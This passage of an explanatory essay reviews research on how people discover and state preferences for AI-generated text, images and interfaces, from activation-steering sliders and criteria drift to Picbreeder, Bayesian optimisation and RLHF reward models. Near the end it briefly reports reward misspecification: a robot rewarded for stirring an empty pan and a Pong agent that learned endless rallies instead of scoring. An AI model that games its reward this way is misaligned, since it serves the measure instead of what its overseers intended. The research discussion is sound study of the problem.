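1. The writer types a prompt, and the model produces 30 drafts from it, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. While a language model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The system takes these from one layer and averages them over each draft, so that every draft becomes a single point in a space with a great many dimensions.
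3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the 30 points are most spread out. It then looks for further directions, at right angles to those already found, that account for as much of the remaining spread as possible. The system keeps at most three.
4. A second language model reads drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives it a name, such as "Formality".
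5. The writer sees a slider for each direction. Moving it changes the activations while the model writes a new version.

In the last step, the system replaces the list of activations h with h + α‖h‖v, where ‖h‖ is the length of h, v is the direction scaled to a length of one, and α is the slider's position, between −1.5 and 1.5. A slider at zero has no effect. With several sliders, the system adds their effects together.

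Sixteen people revised drafts for five tasks, including a description of a thunderstorm, a message asking colleagues to help with a crashed system, and a task of their own. They did each task twice, once by typing instructions and once with sliders. Half started with typing and half with the sliders. Before revising, they said in a sentence or two what they meant to change.

| | Typed instructions | Sliders |
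|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, 1–7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, 1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| Text matched what they had in mind (median, 1–7) | 5 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |

The difference in how well the text matched could easily be due to chance. But all 16 people agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 disagreed that they would have thought to request those changes in a prompt. The other person was neutral.

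Participants' comments suggest that the sliders helped them in different ways. One had asked for "more seriousness" and, on seeing "Formality", said it was "what I meant", so the slider supplied a better word for an existing wish. Another, who wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, liked a slider called "Dissonance" but hadn't known to try it and "couldn't think of how to describe it" beforehand. This participant may have already had the wish but lacked a word for it, or may have formed the wish on reading the label.

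### How much the 15 out of 16 can prove

Only 16 people took part, but an answer this lopsided is unlikely to be luck. Who they were and what the researchers asked them matter more than the size of the sample. Thirteen of them used AI for writing or editing every day, and 11 were between 18 and 24. Such practised users are probably good at thinking of instructions, so the result may be stronger for beginners. But nobody has shown that it holds for a novelist or a lawyer with a long document.

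The question was also difficult to answer. People answered it after using the sliders, for all of them at once, and had to say what they *would* have thought of. Nobody can observe that, so they had to work it out, much as the passers-by had to work out why they preferred one pair of stockings. They had also just enjoyed an easier way of working. Some of the answers are hard to take literally. The message about the crashed system was supposed to be "urgent", and one of its sliders was called "Urgency", so it would be odd if nobody could have thought of asking for a more urgent message.

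A smaller check in *DimSteer* had a more modest result. Eight other people judged the same controls one by one, seeing only their names. They called 78 of 96 useful but only 28 both useful and unanticipated, so they had not anticipated about a third of the useful controls. For controls proposed by a commercial chatbot, the counts were 81 and 16. The participants might have learned more if they had been able to move the sliders.

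An earlier test of the method supports the result from the 15 participants. Eight people made 245 free requests for changes of style across 20 prompts, and 73% of the directions the system found matched something that at least one of them had asked for. But a group asks for more than any one member does. If each of eight people had only a 15% chance of requesting a particular change, the chance that at least one would request it is 1 − 0.85⁸, which is also about 73%. So the sliders probably offered most participants something that they wouldn't have requested but somebody else would have.

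The best evidence would come from what people wrote before they saw the sliders. The study collected those statements, but it compares them with the sliders only through quoted cases and gives no count. The instructions that eight people typed before seeing any sliders could also help. At about three and a half per task, they must have written roughly 140. If hardly any of these concern formality or vividness, and the same people later moved those sliders a long way, their claim that they wouldn't have asked for such changes becomes much more believable.

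A researcher could also test whether the discoveries improved the text. Each participant finished every task twice, which leaves 80 pairs of final drafts. After a month, the researcher could remove the labels and ask the writers which draft in each pair they preferred. During the study, they rated their success equally high with both methods. Perhaps the changes they wouldn't have thought of were pleasant but unimportant. Or perhaps the sliders improved their drafts but also raised their standards, in which case the two ratings aren't comparable.

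People also seem to have missed being able to give instructions in words. A formality slider can't, for example, make the second paragraph mention the budget. When asked which method they would rather use for their own writing, participants split eight to eight. The full system also accepts typed instructions, but the researchers had told participants to rely on the sliders during the slider half of the study, and several wanted both.

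### Standards that change while you grade

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied how people judge large batches of model outputs. A company that runs a model on thousands of documents can't read every output, so it writes criteria and has a program or another model apply them. The researchers built a tool to help with this and gave it to nine people who worked with language models professionally. In the example task, a model had extracted names of people, companies and the like from 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad and edited a list of criteria, while the tool looked for automatic checks that matched their marks.

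Five of the nine participants changed what a criterion meant as they saw more outputs, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output. Two participants had a rule that the extracted items should be proper nouns, and at first they marked an output as bad if it contained even one item that wasn't. After seeing more outputs, both wanted the rule to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. One participant noticed that some outputs said "#Nike" and others "Nike", began to wonder what the rule about hashtags should be, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

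Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They point out that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. In practice this doesn't stop people, because a grader can begin with a rough rule, find an output that the rule gets wrong, and fix the rule. But earlier grades may not fit the new rule, and some participants went back to change theirs. One admitted to marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks, which made the grades more consistent but less accurate.

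A user who relaxes a rule from "all" to "most" may have misjudged what the rule would do, rather than changed her mind about what she wants. Suppose the model extracts five items per tweet and each is a proper noun nine times out of ten. A rule that all five must be proper nouns then rejects 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the outputs, while a rule that most must be (at least three) rejects fewer than 1%. Someone who wanted usable lists may have written "all" expecting it to catch the occasional bad output, then relaxed it after seeing it reject two in five, many of them usable.

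Participants may also have been correcting wording that wasn't their own. All nine had a language model suggest criteria, and although they could edit these, a person who accepts a ready-made rule may not have thought about what it means. The participants also had no use for the names. Someone who needed them to find customers complaining about a company might have known from the start whether "#Nike" counted as a name.

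The criteria might have settled with more time, since the sessions took only 45 to 75 minutes, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it. People were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as students make unexpected mistakes, and they think it is impossible to fix criteria completely before anyone has judged outputs. About an hour with each of nine people can't establish that, but it does suggest that it is risky to write the criteria once and never revisit them. One participant seems to have felt this too, and wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples first.

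### Did they learn something or just adjust to the samples?

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, had people write criteria before seeing any output and revise them afterwards. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services. For each of three requests, such as advice on losing weight, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. Then they read three answers from different models and spent about 15 minutes revising the criteria or adding to them. Five language models did the same exercise for comparison.

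The human participants added criteria when something was wrong or missing. One dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, then wrote that an answer shouldn't include them. She presumably already disapproved of those diets, but it hadn't occurred to her that the model would suggest them, just as it hadn't occurred to the illustrator that the program would offer the publisher her whole week.

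Other additions are more suspicious. None of the experts' criteria concerned visual formatting before they saw the answers, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria each and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods. Another read an answer that began by saying whether a cereal was a good choice, and decided that answers should do this "right away". The criteria of experts, clients and language models became more alike at this stage, often because they described features of the same three answers.

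Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of this is real drift and how much resembles *overfitting*. In machine learning, a model overfits when it adapts so closely to its training examples, including their accidental features, that it does worse on new ones. A dietitian who demands bullet points because one decent answer happened to have them may be doing something similar. The language models also produced criteria that described whatever the answers contained, which strengthens this suspicion and suggests that simple copying is enough to make criteria converge.

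Copying can't explain every criterion, though. After reading the answers, a language model added a criterion asking for an explanation involving the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly foods raise blood sugar. A dietitian who had read the same answers objected to them, writing that they shouldn't use the term. Criteria based on objections can also be flawed, since objections to three particular answers may be of little use in judging a fourth.

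Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs and, if there is money for it, review outputs carefully later. This seems sensible for dietitians, who already know a lot about diets. But they didn't test whether the earlier or the later criteria led to better judgements, so their study can't show which to trust when the two conflict.

A test would need new outputs and some delay. Suppose 80 dietitians write criteria for a good answer, read a few answers, and write criteria again. The researcher randomly assigns half of them to read answers with bullet points and half to read answers in plain paragraphs. A month later, everyone marks the same 30 new answers as good or bad without looking at their criteria. Another person then applies each dietitian's two lists to those answers.

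A dietitian might list her standards for a good answer before reading a few generated samples, list them again afterwards, and then mark 30 new answers. If the samples taught her something about her standards, the second list should predict her marks better than the first, say 26 of 30 against 20. If she overfitted the second list to the samples, it might describe them almost perfectly and still predict only 19 of the new marks.

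The samples may also have changed what she likes, which would not show up in these scores. She would still prefer bullet points a month later, and her second list would predict this well. The two groups would then mark the new answers differently, even though they were assigned their samples at random. To find out whether this constructed preference is also a good one, the researcher would have to see whose patients understood and followed the advice.

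The people who relaxed "all" to "most" may have been settling for what the model could produce. To check this, they could grade a batch from a more accurate model. If they went back to "all", they had wanted it throughout and had relaxed it because the first model fell short.

### Wishes that nobody has put into words

Participants in all these studies saw outputs from models trained mostly on text that other people wrote. De Freitas and colleagues argue that this limits which preferences the outputs can reveal. Their main example of the "articulability gap" is the touchscreen phone. In 2006, they say, consumers couldn't have told anyone that they wanted to operate a phone by swiping. A model trained on language can only reflect preferences that somebody expressed in its training data. More reviews and interview transcripts would only add other expressed preferences, and a larger model wouldn't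 supply the unexpressed ones either. In their view, researchers can find unexpressed preferences only by watching people struggle with existing products.

The 15 people who wouldn't have asked for the sliders' changes aren't a counterexample, because De Freitas and colleagues are talking about preferences that nobody has expressed. The sliders helped these people with preferences that they hadn't expressed but others had. "Formality" and "Vividness" are ordinary words, and the training data must contain countless requests for more of both. Preferences that nobody has expressed are presumably much rarer, and a user will seldom need one for an email or a thunderstorm.

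The argument is also stronger against some uses of AI than others. It works well against asking a model what consumers want, as some companies do when they have it play the part of a customer, because the model's answers have little basis if a preference never appears in its data. But a model can produce something a person will like without containing any record of that preference. An image generator can draw a bakery logo in one uneven line, and the baker can accept it, even if nobody has ever written that they want such a logo.

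De Freitas and colleagues describe a study by Burnap and others in which experienced car-design managers looked at machine-generated designs and came up with explicit ideas about details such as the slope of the hood. The managers had registered these details but hadn't put them into words until a picture drew their attention to them. De Freitas and colleagues treat this as a supporting role for the output, which prompts an expert to notice something but doesn't measure what customers want. But it is the role that matters to a person making something for herself, because she is the only customer.

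What an illustrator can notice about her wishes still depends on what the model produces. De Freitas and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to give similar, typical answers even across separate sessions, and argue that reading such answers makes it harder to think of others. If so, an illustrator who looks at ten ordinary drafts of an email may end up with a narrower idea of a good email than she had before.

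*DimSteer* has a version of this problem because its method looks for the directions in which 30 drafts differ most, so it can't offer a slider for something they all have in common. In the earlier test with free requests, its top two directions covered only 44% of the changes people asked for, and five of the 16 participants in the main study made sliders of their own. If all 30 drafts of the illustrator's email thank the publisher twice, the sliders might let her make those thanks warmer or more formal, but the idea of leaving them out would have to come from her.

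## How can a system find what someone likes by showing candidates?

The illustrator can choose an email without the second thank-you only if a program shows her one, and the baker could accept a loaf drawn in one line only because somebody drew it. A program that learns what people like from their reactions has to show them the right candidate before they lose patience, so the number of candidates they would have to look at matters.

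The 1,024 possible logos differ in ten respects, with two options for each. If the baker liked exactly one and could say which half of the pile contained it, then which half of that half, and so on, ten answers would be enough to find it, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Nine wouldn't always be enough, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 logos.

These answers all have to be right, but people make mistakes. Information theory measures the information in an answer in *bits*. A yes-or-no answer that is always right and splits the possibilities evenly carries one bit, and an answer that is right only half the time carries none. If the baker is right 80% of the time, each answer carries 1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.28 bits. She has to supply ten bits, so a program would need at least 36 answers to be nearly certain of her logo, even if it asked the best possible questions.

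She also can't look at 512 logos and say whether the right one is among them, but she can compare two. If her opinion of one logo doesn't help predict her opinion of the others, each comparison rules out only the loser, so finding her favourite among 1,024 logos takes 1,023 comparisons. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people each compared 600 pairs of phone screens, which took them about two and a half to four hours. At that speed, the baker would need roughly four to seven hours to find one logo.

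She can find her favourite much faster with a partial specification. A brief that settles six of the ten features leaves 16 logos, which she can search in 15 comparisons. The program can also shorten the search by assuming that her taste in one feature doesn't depend on the others. If she likes a wobbly line whatever the typeface, for example, the program can test each feature with a pair of logos that differ only in that feature, and finish after ten pairs. So recognition alone isn't enough to make the search practical. Someone has to narrow down the candidates, or the program needs a model that predicts her reaction to one logo from her reactions to others.

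### Breeding pictures

The problem is far worse for real pictures. A picture of 500 by 400 pixels, with 24 bits of colour for each pixel, contains 4.8 million bits, so it would take 4.8 million perfect answers to single one out. Nearly all of these pictures look like static on an old television. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website that avoided the static by using formulas to draw its pictures.

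The site used *interactive evolution*, which works a bit like breeding dogs:

1. The program shows the user 15 pictures.
2. The user picks the ones they like.
3. The program combines the formulas behind those pictures, changes them slightly at random, and draws 15 new pictures.
4. The user picks again, and continues until they have a picture worth publishing or give up.

Each formula takes the position of a point in the picture and returns the colour at that point. The program builds formulas from simple functions, such as waves, which produce repeated patterns, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. A small change to a formula can therefore widen a whole face, whereas a small random change to the pixels would only add specks. The first formulas are very simple, and the program adds functions as the rounds go on.

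User fatigue is the main obstacle. According to a 2001 review by Takagi, cited by Secretan and colleagues, one person normally lasts 10 to 20 rounds. Picbreeder got around this by letting users start from any picture somebody had already published. By August 2010, three years after it opened, the site had over 7,500 published pictures, and 88.1% of them had been developed from another one. The average picture had taken about 20 rounds in its own session, but 151 including its ancestors' rounds. Stanley writes in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users.

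Secretan and colleagues point out that only 2% of the 763 top-rated pictures had taken 20 rounds or fewer, so one person working alone would probably not have reached the rest. But most pictures on the site took more than 20 rounds, whatever their rating. The top-rated ones had taken 154 rounds on average, hardly more than the others, and the number of rounds had almost no correlation with the rating (0.09). Longer breeding produced more complicated pictures but didn't make people like them more. The people who bred pictures were also unusually keen. Most visitors only looked around, and one person published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the total. A less committed user, such as someone who needs a shop sign by a deadline, may stop before 20 rounds.

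People often ended up with pictures they had apparently not set out to make. One of the best known looks like a skull, and its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a computer could breed such a picture when given it as a target. They used the same formulas and kinds of random change, but replaced the user with a program that favoured the pictures that most resembled the target. It bred 150 pictures at a time instead of 15, for up to 30,000 rounds.

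| Target picture | Rounds it originally took | Automatic runs that reached it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Woolley and Stanley blame the target itself. The early ancestors of the eye picture look nothing like an eye, so a search that keeps the most eye-like pictures discards them. The person who bred the eye picture kept them, presumably because they looked interesting. Woolley and Stanley add that users who come to the site with a fixed goal often find it frustrating.

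The computer did have a harder job than a person would, because it had to match one particular skull by comparing brightness and edges, while somebody who wanted a skull would accept many different ones. Nobody recorded what users were hoping for, so the claim that they weren't looking for a skull is a guess based on how the earlier pictures look. It is a reasonable guess, since few people would choose a doughnut as a first step towards a skull.

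If so, the person who published the skull recognised it without having a description of it in mind, and would probably have published something else if the first screen had been different. Breeding is a good way to come across something you like. The baker could use it to get ideas for a pattern on her paper bags, but she would be unlikely to get a loaf.

### Choosing the next pair

Picbreeder breeds each new screen from the user's latest picks and doesn't use the pictures they turned down earlier. *Bayesian optimisation* uses every answer so far to decide what to show next. Engineers developed it for things that are expensive to test, and in 2007 Brochu and colleagues adapted it to people's comparisons. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a tool for artists who know how a material should look but don't want to study how light reflects off it.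 The tool shows two images at a time, and the artist says which is better.

The baker might want to improve a photograph of her shop with a program that has 12 sliders for brightness, contrast and various colours. For every possible setting of the sliders, the program keeps an estimate of how much she would like the result and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It assumes that she will like similar settings about equally. When she prefers one photo to another, it raises its estimates for settings near the winner, lowers them for settings near the loser, and reduces the uncertainty of both. It also allows for her mistakenly choosing the photo she likes less, which it treats as more likely when she likes the two almost equally.

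The program then chooses the next photo, often by *expected improvement*. Suppose her favourite so far scores 7 out of 10. A slightly brighter version is equally likely to score 6.8 or 7.4, and a very different version is equally likely to score 3 or 9. The different version is worse on average (6 against 7.1), but if she dislikes it, she keeps her current favourite and loses only a few seconds, so the rule counts only possible gains. The brighter version has a 50% chance of gaining 0.4, an expected improvement of 0.2. The different one has a 50% chance of gaining 2, an expected improvement of 1, so the program shows her that one. Once the program has tried the unfamiliar settings, its predictions for them become less uncertain, and the rule starts to select small refinements.

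In the version by Brochu and colleagues, she would see this photo beside her current favourite and choose between them. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) describes a program that gets more information from each round. It takes a flat slice through the space of slider settings, with the current favourite in the middle and the most promising new photo at one corner, and displays the slice as a grid of photos. The user clicks the best one, the grid zooms in around it, and after four clicks the program constructs a new slice.

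In an example from Koyama and colleagues, a user was satisfied with a photo after four rounds, but each round took four clicks on a grid of 25 small photos, so 400 appeared on the screen in total, many of them nearly identical. In their main test, which used simulated users, this method needed fewer rounds than an earlier one that offered a single slider. Their small preliminary study with real people suggested that novices could use the gallery to improve photographs.

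The simulated users had an advantage over real ones because their tastes never changed. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes this. They ask for comparisons instead of scores because scores can shift during a session or depend too much on the first things people see, as the students' prices depended on their social security numbers. But comparisons can shift too. If the baker starts out liking bright photos and grows tired of them, her early answers will keep leading the program to favour bright photos. The program could check for this by repeating one of the first pairs near the end, then give her early answers less weight if she reverses her choice.

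### Eight choices and a written profile

A program has no answers from a new user, so it could start from what other people liked. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) adds this idea to Koyama's gallery. Peng and colleagues apply it to phone screens that a language model generates on request, such as a page for finding restaurants.

Peng and colleagues had 20 participants judge the same 600 pairs of screens. Any two participants agreed on the better screen only 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A program that learned only what most people like would therefore often be wrong about a particular person. Peng and colleagues instead model each new user's preferences as a mixture of those of the earlier participants.

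With only two earlier participants, Ana and Ben, the program starts by assuming that a new user is equally likely to resemble either. It shows her a pair for which Ana would choose the dark screen with a probability of 80% and Ben with a probability of 30%. If she chooses the dark one, the probability that she resembles Ana rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%, and the probability that she resembles Ben falls to 27%. If Ana and Ben were equally likely to choose the dark screen, her answer wouldn't change these probabilities, so the program looks for pairs that should help it most in working out whom she resembles. To predict her opinion of two new screens, it finds similar pairs among the 600 and combines the earlier participants' answers, giving more weight to the people she seems to resemble.

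Peng and colleagues tried this on 12 new people. Each first described the kinds of interfaces they usually liked, typically in about 28 words, and then made eight comparisons. The researchers used four methods to generate screens for 20 new requests, and participants compared the screens without knowing which method had produced each one.

| How the program produced the screen | Share of comparisons won |
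|---|---|
| It generated one screen with no information about the user | 41.3% |
| It generated one from the written profile | 47.5% |
| It generated 16 from the profile, and a language model that had read the profile picked one | 50.9% |
| It picked from the same 16 using the eight comparisons and the earlier participants' answers | 60.4% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both methods picked from the same 16 screens. They picked the same screen in only 23 of 240 cases. Peng and colleagues suggest that comparing screens forces people to make trade-offs that a general description leaves out. For example, some people who said they liked minimal interfaces chose busier ones when the extra information made browsing easier.

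But the eight choices may have contributed little to the result. In an earlier test, Peng and colleagues measured how well their method predicted the choices of a person it had not learned from. It was right 61.1% of the time before that person had answered anything and 62.1% of the time after eight answers, so almost all of its accuracy came from the other participants' answers. The language model that read the profiles did not have those answers. To measure how much the new users' own choices added, the researchers would have needed a fifth method that used only the earlier participants' answers.

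The profiles were also short, and the instructions for writing them were deliberately vague, so more careful profiles might have done much better. The winning method used a specification too, because the program generated all 16 screens from the profile. The study is good evidence for adding comparisons to a profile, but weaker evidence for replacing the profile with them.

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a similar aim for pictures in *PrefGen*. Their system infers a person's taste from a few images that the person liked or disliked, because some preferences are hard to express in text. However, most of its training data came from about 50,000 simulated users, each a language model with a list of around 50 things to like and dislike. Unlike the baker's taste, theirs was fully written down in advance. Recovering such a list from a few images doesn't show that the system can recover a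 taste that nobody could have listed, though Mo and colleagues also used choices by real people.

### "Like this, but cheaper"

A choice between two candidates doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected one, but people can often say what was wrong once they see it. In *example critiquing*, the program shows an example, the person says what to change, and the program uses that critique to choose the next example. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions recommender systems that work this way, and earlier work by Gajos and Weld that combined critiques with choices between two interfaces.

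Suppose the baker is looking for a delivery van. A website shows her one for $18,000, and she asks for one "like this, but cheaper". The site can drop every van at that price or above and sort the rest by how much they resemble the first. Her request may rule out hundreds of vans, whereas a plain "no" would have ruled out only one. She also didn't have to set a budget before she knew what vans cost.

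Her request for a van "like this" but "cheaper" narrows the candidates by price, but it doesn't show whether she liked the first van for its age or its size. One van may cost less because it is older and another because it is smaller. The site could show her one of each and use her choice to work out which matters more to her.

People may hold back a complaint about a generated artefact because they can't tell what else will change. Kim and colleagues showed interfaces made by a language model to ten people, who suggested 332 changes when prompted. But one said he would be reluctant to ask for small changes, because he was "afraid that it would not know where 'here' is" and would redesign everything. Asking for a van "like this" can at worst bring up the wrong van, but a program that generates a new page may spoil the parts the user was happy with.

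Critiquing also depends on having something to criticise. If the van website never mentions noise, the baker may not think of it until she has driven a van at five in the morning. A language model can ask about it instead. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced a general method in which the model writes its own questions and people answer in their own words. It found that this was sometimes more accurate and less effort than having people label examples or write their own prompts. It also suggests that future systems could choose questions by calculating what they are most uncertain about, as Bayesian optimisation does. A 2024 successor, STaR-GATE, aimed to train language models to ask better clarifying questions.

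A question such as "Will you be driving before your neighbours are awake?" can reveal a requirement that no photograph of a van would. But the baker has to imagine the answer, and she may get it wrong.

### When is a question worth the trouble?

Questions take time, and many people would prefer the program to guess. *When to Ask a Question*, the 2026 paper that gave the example of a good-enough email, also contains a mathematical model of the choice between asking and guessing.

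In the model, an email has features with two options each, such as opening with a greeting or not. People fall into two groups, for example those who like long, polite emails and those who like short, direct ones. Each person's taste differs from their group's on some features at random. The program can ask the user about any number of features, then guesses the rest. The user's score is the number of features, minus one for each question and one for each wrong guess.

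Here are the average scores for ten features when people depart from their group's taste 10% of the time:

| Questions | Two equal groups | Nine in ten people belong to one group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

With equal groups, asking one question raises the score because the answer usually reveals the person's group, which helps the program predict the other nine features much better. A second question doesn't raise it further. If people departed from their group's taste 40% of the time, even one question would lower the score, from 5.0 to about 4.7, because the answer would reveal so little about the other features.

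When nine in ten people belong to one group, the program does best on average by asking nothing and giving everyone the majority's email. That email gets nine of ten features right for people in the majority, but only one for people in the minority. So a program that maximises average satisfaction will fail the people with unusual tastes, who would gain the most from a question.

*When to Ask a Question* then tests the idea on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The program had to work out which two kinds each person liked best, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. On average, four questions were best. When the calculation gave much more weight to the people the program served worst, the best number rose to nine and then to ten, which means asking about every kind.

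All of this assumes that people can answer correctly. That seems fair for sushi, which most people who have eaten it can judge from the name. But the baker may not know whether she wants a wheatsheaf until she sees one, and an answer she gives before then could mislead the program about the other features too. In the model, the program also can't show her anything before it decides.

### Does the best technique depend on the task?

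Kim and colleagues built a tool called Ditto that generates an interface from a request, then looks for decisions it had to make without the user, such as how to order a list. It marks some of these in the interface, using techniques such as a question, a set of alternatives or an empty slot. It can also show a rough sketch before it draws the finished version. Its choice of technique depends on the task, including how much harm a wrong guess would do and whether the user could have said what they wanted without seeing anything.

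Twelve people used Ditto for three tasks each, in learning, writing and planning. They responded to 139 of the 330 marks. They later rated 169 preferences and said that 63% had occurred to them only when they saw the mark. This result is less extreme than the one for *DimSteer*'s sliders, but it also relies on people's memory of what they had been thinking.

The results also suggest how much prompting people tolerate. People responded to 24% of marks the first time they saw them, but to only 13–15% of repeated marks. Fatigue may explain part of the drop, but the tool repeated only marks that people had already passed over, which were probably less interesting to begin with. More noticeable marks got more responses (50% against 37%), though some people found them annoying.

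People welcomed the marks they ignored about as much as the ones they used. One participant said she would probably have been satisfied with the first version if she hadn't seen the alternatives. The marks may have kept her from settling for something worse, or they may have made her dissatisfied with something perfectly good. Everyone used the tool throughout, so the study can't show whether the marks led to better interfaces.

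Ditto chooses its techniques to suit the task, but responses differed more between people than between tasks. When three people then used it for three days, their preferences for how it should ask became clearer. Fifteen people in total are too few to settle the matter, but a tool might do better to learn early whether someone prefers questions or pictures than to work it out again for each request.

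### Asking, showing or both

The designer can decide whether to ask in words or show drawings by comparing how many bits of information each gives for the effort. Suppose the baker's answer to "loaf or wheatsheaf?" matches the drawing she would eventually settle on 60% of the time if she only hears the words, and 90% of the time if she sees both drawings. Her answer then carries 0.03 bits in the first case and 0.53 in the second, so the designer learns as much from showing her the drawings once as from asking about 18 such questions. He should show her the drawings unless they take more than 18 times as much effort. Asking in words works better for her colour-blind brother with his paint code, whose answer carries a full bit if the designer asks him for the colour and none if he has to choose by looking.

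So a program should ask a question unless the person probably can't answer it reliably without seeing candidates, in which case it should show some. The percentages are made up, and a designer will rarely know the real ones, but can often tell which is higher. For example, people usually know their budgets, deadlines and opening hours, but seldom know what line thickness they like.

The program should also ask a question only if the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the harm that would result, outweighs the effort of answering. It shouldn't ask the baker about the exact spacing of letters, because she can complain if it looks odd. It should ask whether she has anyone to deliver bread, even if its guess is probably right, because she might discover a mistake only when the orders arrive.

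Most projects need both questions and candidates, and it makes sense to start with questions because each firm answer leaves fewer candidates to show. For the ordering page, the program could ask her about deliveries and refunds, then show two layouts that both respect her answers and differ in one or two important ways. If she rejects both, it should ask what she would change, make only that change, and show the new version beside the old one. It should also occasionally offer something quite different, in case the layouts so far have all been versions of the wrong page. If she still prefers her current favourite after several rounds, the program should stop, because by the twentieth round she may be choosing just to get back to work.

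## What does training AI on human comparisons assume?

The baker may tire after twenty rounds, but a program can need thousands of hours of practice to learn a task. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries things, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward. Usually a programmer writes a formula for the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows what formula to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensors might give a high reward for stirring an empty pan.

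Christiano and colleagues wanted to handle tasks for which people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Earlier researchers had trained programs on human comparisons too, but on much simpler tasks. This version worked with large neural networks, and AI developers later applied the same approach to language models under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It has four steps:

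1. The program moves a simulated robot about, at first almost at random.
2. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
3. A second program, the *reward model*, adjusts the scores it gives to the robot's movements until they fit the person's answers so far.
4. The first program practises to earn higher scores, which produces new movements and new clips.

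All four steps happen at the same time. The person judges less than 1% of what the robot does, and the reward model scores the rest.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight simulated-robot tasks that already had a reward formula. They hid the formula from the program and used it only to score the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the program did nearly as well as one trained with the real formula. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. But each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers judged two of the tasks because time was short.

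They also taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip, for which they had no formula. After 900 comparisons, it could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The researchers did all the judging themselves, in under an hour. They knew what they were looking for, and "backflip" is a fairly good description of it. The contractors who judged the other tasks had also read a sentence or two about what the robot should do. In one task, the instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and it learned better from their answers than from answers calculated with the real formula. So these people judged clips against a short brief, while the baker had to find out what she wanted from the drafts.

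The comparisons also have to continue during training. In a test with the video game Pong, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Nobody had compared clips of such rallies, because the program couldn't play them when the comparisons were collected.

### From choices to scores

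The reward model gives each output a score, r, and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people will prefer one to the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings use the same idea. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes click the wrong clip even when the better one is obvious. For a gap of 1, the formula alone gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. With random answers included, the chance is 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50% = 71%.

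| Gap between the scores | Chance that people prefer A | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from people's choices. If people choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, a score for A that is 1 point higher than B's fits their answers best. The model can then predict comparisons that nobody has made. If people also choose B over C 73% of the time, A must be 2 points ahead of C, so people should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they usually choose C instead, no set of scores can fit all three results.

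The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. The draft with the highest score can therefore still be one that the baker would never put on her door.

The formula works less well when people want different things. Suppose half of a group of illustrators prefer a warm email to a curt one by 2 points, and the other half prefer the curt one by the same amount. The first half choose the warm email 88% of the time and the second half 12% of the time, for an average of 50%. The model therefore gives both emails the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference. If 60% of the illustrators preferred warmth, the average would be 58% and the warm email would score about 0.3 points higher. A program trained on these scores would write warm emails for everybody.

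For the scores to represent what people want, at least four things have to be roughly true:

- Each output has a fixed score for a given person.
- People's errors are independent of one another.
- People share the same taste.
- They can see what makes an output good.

### The same person, three days later

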